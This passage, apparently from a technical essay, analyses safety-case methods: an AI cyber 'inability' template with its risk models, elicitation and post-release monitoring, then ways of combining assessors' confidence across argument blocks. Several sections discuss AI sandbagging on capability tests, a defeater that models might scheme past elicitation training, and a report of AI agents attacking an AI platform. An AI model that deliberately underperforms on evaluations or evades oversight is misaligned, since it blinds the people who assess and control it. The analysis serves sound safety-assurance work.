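Writing this down shows that it is false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2024 suggestions for further research, which mention more frequent attacks and attacks that AI systems carry out on their own. They called the latter speculative. By August 2026, OpenAI had to specify in its first assessment of Astra that the model "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", an AI platform that other OpenAI agents had attacked in July (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A developer would therefore need extra subclaims about the number of attacks and the system acting alone.

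The template then splits conventional attacks into risk models. Goemans and colleagues give three example attack methods (exploiting vulnerabilities, personalised phishing and writing malware) and define three kinds of target. With seven tiers of attacker, that gives 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 risk models. Nine of them involve a well-resourced nation state, which is already in the top tier, so by definition no system could uplift it.

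Testing every risk model would be expensive, so the template asks developers to test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system can't enable those, Goemans and colleagues consider it "unlikely" that it poses a serious danger elsewhere. That word marks the step as inductive. The missing premise is:

> A system that can't enable the easiest risk models can't enable the harder ones.

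This may hold for people, who usually learn basic skills first, but it is less certain for AI systems, whose strengths can be uneven. An expert can also use a half-right answer that would leave a beginner stuck, so a system might fail to uplift a non-expert and still uplift a practitioner. A developer could support the premise with results from earlier models, if those models failed the harder risk models whenever they failed the easier ones. Otherwise it would be safer to test a few risk models at every tier.

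Governments may keep some attack methods secret, and Goemans and colleagues treat this as a defeater for the choice of risk models. They suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

### From attackers to test scores

The claim about the technical non-expert is the last one in the branch about people. The step below it splits the ability into finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and replaces each half with a claim about test scores. Two separate blocks would be clearer, because a reviewer could accept the split and still doubt the tests. The split also has a weakness, because a system might be mediocre at both halves and still give a non-expert enough help with each to complete an attack. Goemans and colleagues record a similar defeater, that scores within or between the suites may not reflect real ability because skills interact.

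The side-claim for the substitution is that the tasks and thresholds are adequate. A developer can support the choice of tasks by showing that the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success in those steps. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how well people in each tier do on the same tasks without help from the AI system. Experiments are the best way to measure this, but a volunteer in a study may try less hard than a criminal. Evaluators may also face commercial pressure to pick tasks on which the system does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend outside validation.

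The template assumes that if the tasks and the thresholds are both adequate, the whole test is. One thing this leaves out is the number of attempts. Suppose the system solves a certain task once in every 100 tries, and each try is independent. In an evaluation with ten tries, the chance that it never succeeds is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The evaluators would probably record that the system can't solve the task. At $3 a try, the technical non-expert's $1,000 buys 333 tries, and the chance of at least one success is:

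1 − 0.99³³³ ≈ 0.96

Even if the task and the threshold were both well chosen, the conclusion would still be wrong for this attacker. A third subclaim would fix this by stating that the evaluators either allowed as many attempts as the attacker could make or worked out what more attempts would achieve.

Evaluators can also run the tests in several ways. In a human uplift study, people work on the tasks with the AI system through a chat window. In an automated evaluation, the system works as an agent, with or without a person overseeing it. The template calls for more than one setup because a skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting. The side-claim that the developer chose the right setups rests on expert opinion.

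### The measured claim at the bottom

The branch ends with the claim that the system "did not score higher than" the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite in one automated evaluation with human oversight. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests treating this measured claim as certain once the evidence is available, because it follows directly from the results.

The measured claim, that the AI system didn't score higher than the apprentice baseline, doesn't quite match the claims above it. Suppose an apprentice typically solves 20 of the 50 tasks and the system also solves 20. The measured claim is then true, but a non-expert who uses the system can now perform as well as an apprentice, which the template defines as uplift. The claim should be that the system scored lower than the apprentice baseline, preferably by a margin large enough to rule out luck.

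The evidence step also needs a side-claim about provenance. An independent review can catch mistakes in running the evaluation or interpreting its results, but the template has no claim that the tested model is the one the developer will release. A developer might test an early version and then train the model further. A suitable side-claim would be:

> The tested model is the released model, and in the tests it had at least the tools and settings that users will have.

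### Did the evaluators bring out the full ability?

A low score shows inability only if the evaluators elicited the system's best performance, and the template divides failures to do so into two kinds. "Prosaic underelicitation" means that the evaluators didn't try as hard as the attacker foreseeably would. "Sandbagging" means that the AI system deliberately performed badly.

For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators should improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it on suitable examples. They should continue until they see no accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. The evidence would include a report on the process, records of individual runs, and signs that the evaluators had kept up with the best methods in use elsewhere. Training the model on worked solutions also gives some evidence against sandbagging,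 because such training would make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability.

Several defeaters remain. Some developers keep their best methods private, and a nation state may have better training examples than the evaluators. The training might also fail to bring out an ability the model has.

The template assumes that the two kinds of failure are the only important ones. However, it defines prosaic underelicitation, roughly, as falling short of what an attacker could "reasonably foreseeably" do. If somebody finds a surprising new way to improve the model a year after its release, the score will have been too low even though the evaluators weren't careless and the model wasn't sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues propose cautious thresholds as a defence against some of the other defeaters, which would also help here. If the apprentice solves 20 tasks, the developer could require the system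 to solve fewer than 10, so that an attacker who later doubled the system's score would still fall short of the apprentice.

### Rebuilding the claim about novel attacks

The other half of the cyber claim is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on what the developer does after release. It attaches three kinds of evidence directly to the claim: monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. No intermediate claims connect these measures to the absence of risk, so the step is inductive and its side-claim is missing.

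*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* fills the gap with hypothetical claims. One is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. A decomposition splits this by stage:

- monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day;
- the developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection;
- staff take the system offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false.

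The side-claim is that these activities happen one after another with no delay between them, so their times can be added to give 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days. A careful reviewer would still ask when the last time limit starts. The top claim could become false on the day the attack begins, but staff can act only once somebody knows. The subclaim should therefore count from the day the revised case shows that the top claim is false.

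Each stage has its own evidence and side-claim. In the last stage, the evidence is the emergency test and the side-claim is that the test represents real conditions. The paper treats this step as inductive.

Another branch concerns how much damage an attack could do. Its measured claim is that no past novel attack caused losses of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. A substitution leads from this to the useful claim that a novel attack using AI won't cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The side-claim rests on an outside theory, which would have to show that attacks using AI will do no more damage than past attacks did without it. This is doubtful because the purpose of the case is to deal with what AI might change.

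The two branches also count their seven days from different points, response time from the start of the attack and past losses from detection. The difference matters because, according to a defeater in the same paper, some novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks. Suppose an attack costs $50 million a day and nobody notices it for 30 days. Losses in the seven days after detection are $350 million, well under the limit. But the system stays online for 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 days, and by then losses have reached $1.8 billion. To join the branches, the author would have to measure past losses from the start of each attack and claim that taking the system offline stops the damage. That claim is false for malware that has already spread and for a model whose users have their own copies.

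The paper doesn't present this fragment as a strong argument, and it notes that the fragment counts only financial harm. It also identifies a problem that better wording can't fix. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 lets the developer accept it as a residual risk after assessing how likely and how serious it is. Here the developer would have to assess the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe, and the template introduced monitoring because nobody could make that assessment.

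The paper also estimated how likely the template's eight defeaters are to hold. It used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, as simulated experts that revised their estimates over several rounds. Seven defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme their way past the training meant to expose hidden abilities, received 19%. The estimates varied little over ten runs, but this shows only that the model was consistent, because all 50 copies share the same blind spots. The method had done well on 100 public forecasting questions, which modestly supports using it on questions about developers' behaviour. According to the paper, developers will probably reduce most of these doubts with further work.

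### What fails for a Critical model

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems. It also covers one that can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Either ability would let a data analyst do things far beyond an apprentice. If OpenAI has classified Astra correctly, the claims in the template would stand as follows:

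| Claim | Status for a model at the Critical level |
|---|---|
| It didn't score above the apprentice baseline | Almost certainly false |
| It can't uplift a technical non-expert | False |
| It gives no uplift in conventional attacks, even without safeguards | False |
| It poses no risk of novel attacks | Doubtful, and dependent on monitoring |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported, but possibly true |
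| The evaluators brought out its full ability | No longer needed |

The last row is there because elicitation matters only for low scores. A system that scores highly has the ability, and better elicitation could only reveal more.

The claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" loses its support but may still be true, because safeguards might keep the risk acceptable. The subclaim beneath it includes the words "even absent safeguards", so adding safeguards can't support it. The developer has to remove the subclaim and build a different argument. In an ordinary report, the conclusion could stay the same while the reason for it changed, without notice, from a lack of capability to the presence of safeguards.

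The structure shows this only if somebody updates it. If a developer never repeated the tests, every branch of the diagram would still end in evidence. Goemans and colleagues include a procedure for revising the case when the threats change, and it should also apply when the model changes.

The AI Security Institute expected the argument to stop working at some point. Its note accompanying the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, recommends the template for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because doubts about the tests, the thresholds and sandbagging then matter more. For stronger systems, the institute expected developers to argue from safeguards, but still to need some claims of inability, for instance that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

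OpenAI released Astra after warning about its hacking skills (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find software flaws, confirm that an attacker could use them, and keep to limits that researchers choose. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) identifies it as a version of Astra. OpenAI now advertises the ability that a case built on the template would have to rule out.

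Instead of claiming no uplift, a safety case for such a model could claim that only suitable users can reach the model and that it stays within the scope those users set. The second claim would need its own chain from measured claims to useful ones. "Trained to stay within scope" describes only the training. A reviewer would want test results showing that the model does stay within scope, and a side-claim that the tests represent real use.

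### The missing concretion

Goemans and colleagues say they mainly use decomposition and substitution, and they never call a step a concretion. They write that they "concretise" a risk model into test tasks, but this step is a substitution because it replaces an ability with test scores.

A concretion would fit naturally at the top, where "safe" has to become a level of risk. The template moves from "safe" to "no unacceptable risk" without a block and leaves "unacceptable" undefined. Goemans and colleagues did this deliberately, arguing that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for these systems and that a figure would suggest more rigour than the evidence allows. They assume that somebody outside the case has decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits of AI into account. An appendix defines other terms, such as "uplift" and "technical non-expert", but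 only by stipulation, so a reviewer has no side-claim to challenge.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests defining an unacceptable risk by the probability of losing more than a certain amount of money or number of lives, and leaves the figures blank. With invented figures, a concretion block could have this subclaim:

> In the first year after release, the probability that the system contributes to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion is at most 1%.

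Its side-claim would be that the authority responsible for the release accepts the 1% limit. A reviewer could then ask who set that limit and whether it should also cover deaths. But the branch below would no longer support the claim, because test scores don't show how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed or how much damage they will do. The author would need a calculation with evidence for each of these. This supports Goemans and colleagues' decision not to use a number, but somebody must then judge whether "no uplift" is enough for "no unacceptable risk". A side-claim should at least identify who makes that judgement.

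Lower down, the template and the later paper do replace vague terms with claims that people can check:

| Vague term | Checkable claim |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable cyber risk | None in the template; for novel attacks, the later paper uses a loss of more than $1 billion in seven days |
| An attacker with little skill | Someone with some technical background but little or no security knowledge, up to $1,000 and several weeks |
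| Helps an attacker | The attacker performs as well as someone in a higher tier |
| Can't find vulnerabilities | The system didn't score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite |
| Thorough elicitation | Evaluators kept improving the setup until accidental failures stopped and gains became small |
| Responds quickly to new attacks | Detection within 1 day, a revised case within 5 more and the system offline within 1 more |

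## How confidence passes through the blocks

An assessor who accepts every claim in a case may still be surer of some than of others. They might be 99% sure that a test oracle is sound but only 90% sure that a list of hazards is complete. It isn't obvious how sure they should then be of the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish internal probabilities, which are part of a claim (such as a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 1,000), from external probabilities, which express an assessor's confidence that the claim is true. They advise anyone who needs a reliability figure to put it in the top claim. External probabilities are better for finding weak parts of an argument, or for deciding how much assurance work to omit for a less critical system.

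An external figure can also reduce the testing that an internal one needs:

> pfd = P(a faulty system fails on a demand) × P(the system is faulty)

Suppose a case makes an assessor 90% confident that a system has no critical faults, and tests show that a faulty version would fail on at most 1 demand in 100. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. At 99% statistical confidence, these tests require 459 failure-free demands, whereas testing for 1 in 1,000 directly requires 4,603. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this calculation simplifies some points, such as the difference between chance and lack of knowledge. The reduction in testing also depends on the 90%, so it matters how the assessor arrived at it.

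### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Up to 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby used two rules, which both start from the logical form of a step. The parent claim follows if the side-claim W and the subclaims S are all true, so they took confidence in the parent to be confidence that all of these are true together:

> P(W and S) = P(W) × P(S, given W)

Assessors normally estimate P(S) without mentioning W. Bloomfield and Rushby argued that this is close enough, because all the claims in a sound case are true, so the assessor has in effect already assumed W. The product rule therefore multiplies the separate figures:

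> confidence in parent = confidence in W × confidence in S₁ × … × confidence in Sₙ

The other rule uses doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The chance that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so:

> doubt in parent ≤ doubt in W + doubt in S₁ + … + doubt in Sₙ

This holds however the premises depend on one another, so it is the more cautious rule. For a block with five subclaims and a side-claim, each at 0.95, the results are:

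- product: 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74
- summed doubts: 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70

The two results are close when the doubts are small and differ more as the doubts grow. When confidence in each of the six premises is 0.90, the results are 0.53 and 0.40.

### Why deep arguments score so badly

Suppose every block has four premises (three subclaims and a side-claim), each premise rests on another block of the same kind, and the assessor is 99% sure of everything at the bottom.

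| Levels of blocks | Premises at the bottom | Top claim, product | Top claim, summed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.08 | 0 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give 0.52 and 0.07 for the last two products because they round at each level. Either way, an assessor who is 99% sure of each of the 256 items at the bottom ends up with almost no confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how aircraft can be so safe if calculations like this give such low figures. Part of their answer is that the rules take no account of the kind of system. A flight control system recalculates its commands many times a second, so it can correct the effect of a small fault within a few cycles.

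Both rules also give the same answer whatever the shape of the argument. The product for the top claim is the product of all the figures at the bottom, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Six items at 0.95 give 0.74 whether they sit in one block or in three layers. Similarly, the doubt in the top claim is the sum of all the doubts at the bottom.

When confidences are multiplied, deleting part of a case raises the calculated confidence. If testing (0.95) and static analysis (0.90) both support a claim, the product is 0.855. Without the static analysis, it is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2024 that deleting a branch normally leaves the step above it no longer deductive, so the author has to repair the argument. But they made an exception for redundant branches, and a second, independent source of evidence is redundant in this sense.

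Splitting a large inference into smaller steps can also lower the calculated confidence. For its more demanding levels, DO-178C requires an argument from code to low-level requirements and then to high-level requirements. For level D, the argument can go straight from code to high-level requirements. Two short steps are more convincing than one long one, but they need more evidence, and under either rule each extra item lowers the total. The two-step argument scores better only if the assessor gives its evidence much higher figures or adjusts the result by hand.

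### The 2025 method

In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use. Their December 2025 revision of the replacement method starts from "concerns", which are possible situations in which the parent claim is false. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and confidence depends on how many they eliminate between them. The logic stays the same, so assessors have to accept every premise as true before they calculate anything. The general formula is:

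> confidence in parent = k × combined confidence in subclaims × confidence in side-claim

The factor k stands for the strength of the inference and is normally 1.

Concretion and substitution blocks have only one subclaim, so confidence in the parent claim is the product of confidence in the subclaim, confidence in the side-claim, and a factor k that the assessor judges for the inference. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor is 80% confident of a test coverage claim and 90% confident of the side-claim, and sets k at 0.95 for the inference from coverage to "no unreachable code". The result is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. By setting k below 1, the assessor admits that the step lacks a premise. The result is best read as a lower limit, because the formula leaves out cases where the subclaim is false but the parent is still true, such as code that has no unreachable parts even though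 the tests fell short.

For decompositions, the calculation depends on why the step has several subclaims.

**Diverse subclaims** support the same parent claim in different ways, so the parent claim is in doubt only where all of them fall short. If their weaknesses are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%. The assessor must judge whether both methods could be wrong for the same reason, such as having examined the wrong version of the code.

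Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent, which lowers the result to about 90%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right, because finding that a second method may not be independent is no reason to distrust the first. If only independence is in question, the assessor can fall back on 95% when the side-claim is false:

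0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99

**Partitioned subclaims** each cover a separate share of the concerns, such as one hazard. The assessor weights each subclaim by its share and adds the results. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone and 10% from everything else, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

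Multiplying the weighted average by 99% confidence that the partition is sound gives 89.6%. The assessor must judge the type of parent claim as well as the weights. The average is right for "the system will cope with the next hazardous event" if the weights are the chances of each kind of event. It is wrong for "the system copes with all three kinds of event", because that claim is false if any subclaim is false. Confidence in it can't exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures, and could be as low as 65% if no two subclaims can be false together. Many safety claims are of the second type.

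**Contained subclaims** overlap completely, as when a team runs a large test campaign and later repeats part of it. The repeat eliminates no new concerns, so the parent claim takes the highest confidence among its subclaims. If the campaign gives 90% and the repeat 80%, the parent gets 90%, whereas treating them as diverse would give 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case except as a cautious fallback when the assessor can't show that two sources are independent.

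**Cumulative subclaims** build on one another, like the three stages of the seven-day response to a novel cyberattack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* put confidence in the stages at 48%, 81% and 56%, so:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22

This is the old product rule. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is exact here because each estimate already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. The assessor has to check that each estimate does assume this. Adding the doubts instead would give zero confidence, because they total 115%.

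They also apply the formulas to one set of figures, three subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, leaving out the side-claim:

| How the assessor reads the step | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about dependence | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidence figures | 0.61 |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, with later figures assuming earlier success | 0.76 |
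| Partitioned, equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | Weighted average | 0.86 |
| Contained | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Diverse | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The label on the step changes the doubt from 45% to 0.3%, so a reviewer should examine the choice of label before arguing about whether confidence in a subclaim should be 0.85 or 0.90.

The new method prevents most of the collapse in deep arguments. If every block in the four-level example is an equal partition, confidence in the top claim is 0.85 instead of 0.08. All the remaining loss comes from multiplying by confidence in the side-claims, so a chain of slightly doubtful side-claims still lowers the result noticeably.

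### Subclaims that depend on one another

Some subclaims depend on one another in more complicated ways. A mistake in a specification, for instance, can make both the software and the test oracle wrong, so that faulty software passes its tests. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for such blocks. An analyst has to build the network by hand because an argument diagram doesn't record these dependencies.

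In the paper's example, incorrect software has a 33% chance of passing its tests. This drops to 13% if the team starts testing only when it has high confidence that the specification is testable. The paper describes its input probabilities as "plucked from the air", and the printed inputs give about 14% and 8% instead. The published results match an 86% chance that incorrect software passes when the test oracle is bad, but the printed table has 30%. The advice to make sure the specification is testable before testing holds with either figure.

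### Counterexamples to confidence calculations

Earlier methods for calculating confidence have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them. Five used Bayesian networks, six used forms of evidential reasoning that keep belief and disbelief separate, and one used weighted averages. In earlier summaries, Bloomfield and Rushby counted five, five and two in these categories.

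Each method's proposers had typically shown that it gave a plausible answer for one example. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed its inputs to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They reasoned that one plausible answer can't show that a method is trustworthy, so they looked for an implausible one, which would be enough to cast doubt on it. Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 methods could give implausible results, but the NASA report's table lists counterexamples for nine. It records an empirical assessment for only two.

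One counterexample concerns a claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards. The side-claim is that the hazard list is complete. When confidence in the side-claim falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, the original method lowers confidence in safety only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method escapes this counterexample because it multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so confidence in safety falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 would already have rejected the case, because nobody could accept a side-claim with a 0.01% chance of being true.

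Another example involves a parent claim with many subclaims, all but one of them strong. The weak one barely lowers the average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would never have judged the weak subclaim true, so the calculation would not take place.

That works when the weak subclaim is hopeless, but a middling one is more difficult. Suppose a system has 20 equally weighted hazards, and the assessor is 99% sure that the system copes with each of 19 of them and 70% sure about the last. Seventy percent may well be enough for a busy assessor to accept the subclaim, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own cyberattack calculation uses figures of 48% and 56%. The average is:

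(19 × 0.99 + 0.70) / 20 ≈ 0.98

However, the claim that the system copes with all 20 hazards can't be more likely than its weakest part, so confidence in it should be at most 70%. Summing the doubts gives a lower limit of 51%. The counterexample therefore still applies to partitions in which every part has to hold. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old rules as a supplementary warning, since both are sensitive to weak subclaims. In this example, a reviewer would see the gap between 98% and 51% and look for the cause.

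The critics also object that an average can depend on how finely the author divides the claim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each smaller piece of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. A better answer is to weight the subclaims by risk. If the second subclaim covers half the risk, it keeps half the weight however finely the author splits the first, and the average stays at 72.5%.

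### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A confidence figure of 50% could mean that the evidence is mixed or that there isn't any. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to distinguish these cases. Each claim gets an "opinion" consisting of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With the paper's usual settings, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give belief 0.8, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.2. If there are no observations, uncertainty is 1.

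The method is compositional, so an assessor can work out the opinion on the top claim from the opinions below it and the links between them. The paper uses GSN diagrams, but their links serve much the same purpose as steps in CAE. For each link, the assessor judges how credible the conclusion would be if the premise were true and how credible it would be if the premise were false. Bloomfield and Rushby's factor k covers only the first judgement.

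Herd and colleagues also choose the calculation according to why a claim has several subclaims. When several sources support one claim, they fuse the opinions, which resembles the treatment of diverse subclaims. When a claim holds only if all its subclaims do, they use subjective logic's version of multiplication, which suits the 20 hazards better than an average would. Their method also marks an assumption as "consumed" once an assessor has allowed for it, so that nobody subtracts the same doubt again higher in the argument.

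In the worked example, the evidence varies in strength, and the top claim ends up with belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. An assessor can see from this that the main problem is missing knowledge rather than evidence against the claim. Even with perfect evidence, belief reaches only 0.86, because each link adds some uncertainty of its own.

One of the subclaims in this example has no evidence beneath it. With fusion, total confidence in the claim stays fairly high because of the other source. Under Assurance 2.0, the missing evidence would leave the top claim unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby object to evidential reasoning in general on similar grounds, arguing that such methods are meant to judge soundness, counterarguments and strength all at once.

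Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for fusing and multiplying opinions assume independent evidence, which is often unrealistic, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset. Assessors would also have to supply two judgements for every link, and larger arguments have more links. Like most of the methods that Graydon and Holloway criticised, this method and the 2025 one each come with an example but no experiment. Neither paper tests whether assessors who calculate confidence this way make better decisions about real systems.

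## Are five blocks enough for real cases?

The 2025 confidence method works only once somebody has divided an argument into steps and decided what kind of step each one is. Whether five kinds are enough for this can mean several things:

- Can an author express any argument with the five blocks?
- Do real cases contain only steps of these five types?
- Do the types help people to write and review cases?

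The blocks do very well at expressing arguments, but that turns out to be an easy test.

### Why almost any step fits

Three of the five blocks are enough to label nearly every step in any case. An author can call a reasoning step with one subclaim a substitution, because that block's general form, "property A of one thing ensures property B of another", fits almost any pair of claims. The author can call a step with several subclaims a decomposition in which each subclaim has its own property to meet. Evidence incorporation covers the steps that start from an observation.

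Even an absurd step fits. Here is one drawn as a substitution:

> Subclaim: The moon was full on the night of the brake test.
>
> Side-claim: If the moon was full on the night of the brake test, the train's brakes work.
>
> Parent claim: The train's brakes work.

The subclaim and side-claim together entail the parent claim, so the step is deductive. But the author has written the same kind of side-claim as the useless one in Tim's case, which only repeated the step that somebody doubted. An author can always write such a side-claim, so it is unremarkable that the blocks can express every step in a case.

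It is more useful to ask whether the block type leads people to the right side-claim. A reviewer who sees "substitution" on the moon step will ask what connects the moon with the brakes, and the step will fail. A reviewer who sees a decomposition by hazard will ask whether the list is complete and whether hazards can combine.

Sometimes a step fits a type, but the usual question for that type is the wrong one to ask. Suppose a team uses both testing and static analysis to show that a program has no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby draw this as a decomposition, but each subclaim is about the whole program, so there are no parts to check for completeness. The reviewer should ask instead whether both methods could be wrong for the same reason.

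In 2015, before he and Bloomfield developed Assurance 2.0, Rushby wrote that unrestricted decomposition is too general to serve as a building block and needs more specialised versions. The nine kinds of decomposition, such as by component or by hazard, are one way to specialise it. The 2025 confidence method adds another by separating subclaims that cover different concerns from subclaims that address the same concerns in different ways. The label "decomposition" therefore gives an author little help unless they also choose a more specific kind.

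### When the wrong label does harm

Concretion and substitution both normally infer one claim from another. The CLARISSA software applies the same basic rule to both, treating the parent claim as true if the subclaim and side-claim are true. Swapping the labels usually makes no difference to the software, but it can change what people check.

Varadarajan and colleagues give an example of concretion in which the claim that something "is correct" is supported by the more precise claim that it "satisfies DO-178C". If this is a concretion, the side-claim is about what "correct" means, and a regulator's acceptance of DO-178C seems to settle it. If it is a substitution, the side-claim is that software that satisfies DO-178C does what its requirements demand. This side-claim needs evidence, because a team could meet all of the standard's objectives and still leave a mistake in the code.

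If the step is labelled a concretion, people could therefore accept it without asking whether the software is correct. It would be clearer to use two steps, a concretion that defines "correct" as "satisfies its requirements", then a substitution that argues that compliance with DO-178C is good enough evidence that the software satisfies them. An author can tell the two blocks apart by asking what would show that the step is wrong. If new facts about the software could, at least part of the step is a substitution.

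The label also affects the logic in one place. Under the rules Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2024, a substitution from a measured claim to a useful claim can have three outcomes, depending on the weight of the evidence. Suppose the measured claim is "the tests found three failures" and the useful claim is "the software has no faults". If the author labels the step a substitution, the useful claim is false, because the evidence counts strongly against it. If the author labels the step a concretion, the general rule applies. The measured claim is true, so if the side-claim also counts as true, "the software has no faults" is treated as true until somebody attaches a defeater. CLARISSA didn't yet implement the rules for false claims at the time, so this is more a risk in the design than a known fault in the tool.

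Confusing calculation with decomposition is less dangerous if the side-claim covers both. In a HARMONICS diagram that Rushby reproduces, one argument box is labelled as a decomposition by sources of doubt "and calculation of overall doubt". Its side-claim is that the team has identified the sources of doubt and that adding the doubts together is conservative. An author who thought of the step only as a decomposition might have left out the claim about adding.

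The same goes for the step from failure-free tests to a reliability figure. Calling it a substitution draws attention to whether the tests represent real use, and calling it a calculation draws attention to the formula, but the step needs both checks.

### What real cases contain

The claim that the five block types cover real cases still rests on the designers' own review, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) add no figures to support it.

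It would be hard for outsiders to repeat that review. Chen, Deng and Du (2023) note in *Trusta* that most concrete assurance cases remain unpublished, for reasons such as security and confidentiality. The cases can also be very long. According to the same paper, a typical one for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents.

The public examples use the block types unevenly. Rushby counts four decompositions in the HARMONICS diagram, the power grid case has no calculation block, and the cyber template relies mainly on decomposition and substitution. The sample is too small to show that any type is unnecessary, but it suggests that the hard choice for an author is often which kind of decomposition to use. The list of five doesn't help with that choice.

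A small experiment could test whether the five blocks cover real cases. Two people who had no part in designing the blocks would be given the same 100 steps from cases written without the blocks. Working independently, they would label each step as one of the five types or "none of these". The steps marked "none of these" would show what the blocks miss, and the disagreements would show where the types overlap.

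The researchers would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose both people call half the steps decompositions, a fifth substitutions, a fifth evidence incorporation, and a twentieth each concretion and calculation. If they had assigned these labels at random, the share of steps on which they agreed would be about:

0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.335

Agreement on 60 steps would therefore be much better than chance, but disagreement on the other 40 would still be a serious problem for a method in which reviewers look for faults by block type.

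*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) offers a partial model for this kind of work. Diemert used a set of argument fragments to evaluate how expressive his language for assessing confidence is, and also tried the language in a case study. Using fragments might suit the blocks too, because they are easier to share than whole confidential cases.

### Refutation and the sixth block

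In May 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues still wrote that there were "just five kinds" of block. By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby counted six, adding the exact defeater, which they also call a negation block.

An ordinary defeater gives a reason to doubt a claim. An exact defeater states the opposite of the claim, and the author uses it as a step in the main argument. For the claim "the light is OK", the exact defeater is "the light is faulty". The rules are simple:

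| "The light is faulty" | "The light is OK" |
|---|---|
| False | True |
| True | False |
| Unsupported | Unsupported |

Authors need this block to argue by elimination, which means assuming that something is wrong and then ruling it out. The other reasoning blocks can't do this. If an author put "the light is faulty" below "the light is OK" as an ordinary subclaim, refuting it would only leave the parent claim unsupported. Worse, confirming it would help to establish that the light is OK.

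An author can reach the same conclusion without the sixth block by rewording the argument. Suppose the only possible faults are in the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Ruling out "the bulb is faulty, or the switch is faulty, or the wiring is faulty" is logically the same as showing:

> the bulb is OK, and the switch is OK, and the wiring is OK

This is an ordinary decomposition, but the exact defeater is useful for other reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that arguing from the opposite side can guard against confirmation bias. They also need a way to represent refutation when an author answers an ordinary defeater, since the claim being refuted is already in the diagram.

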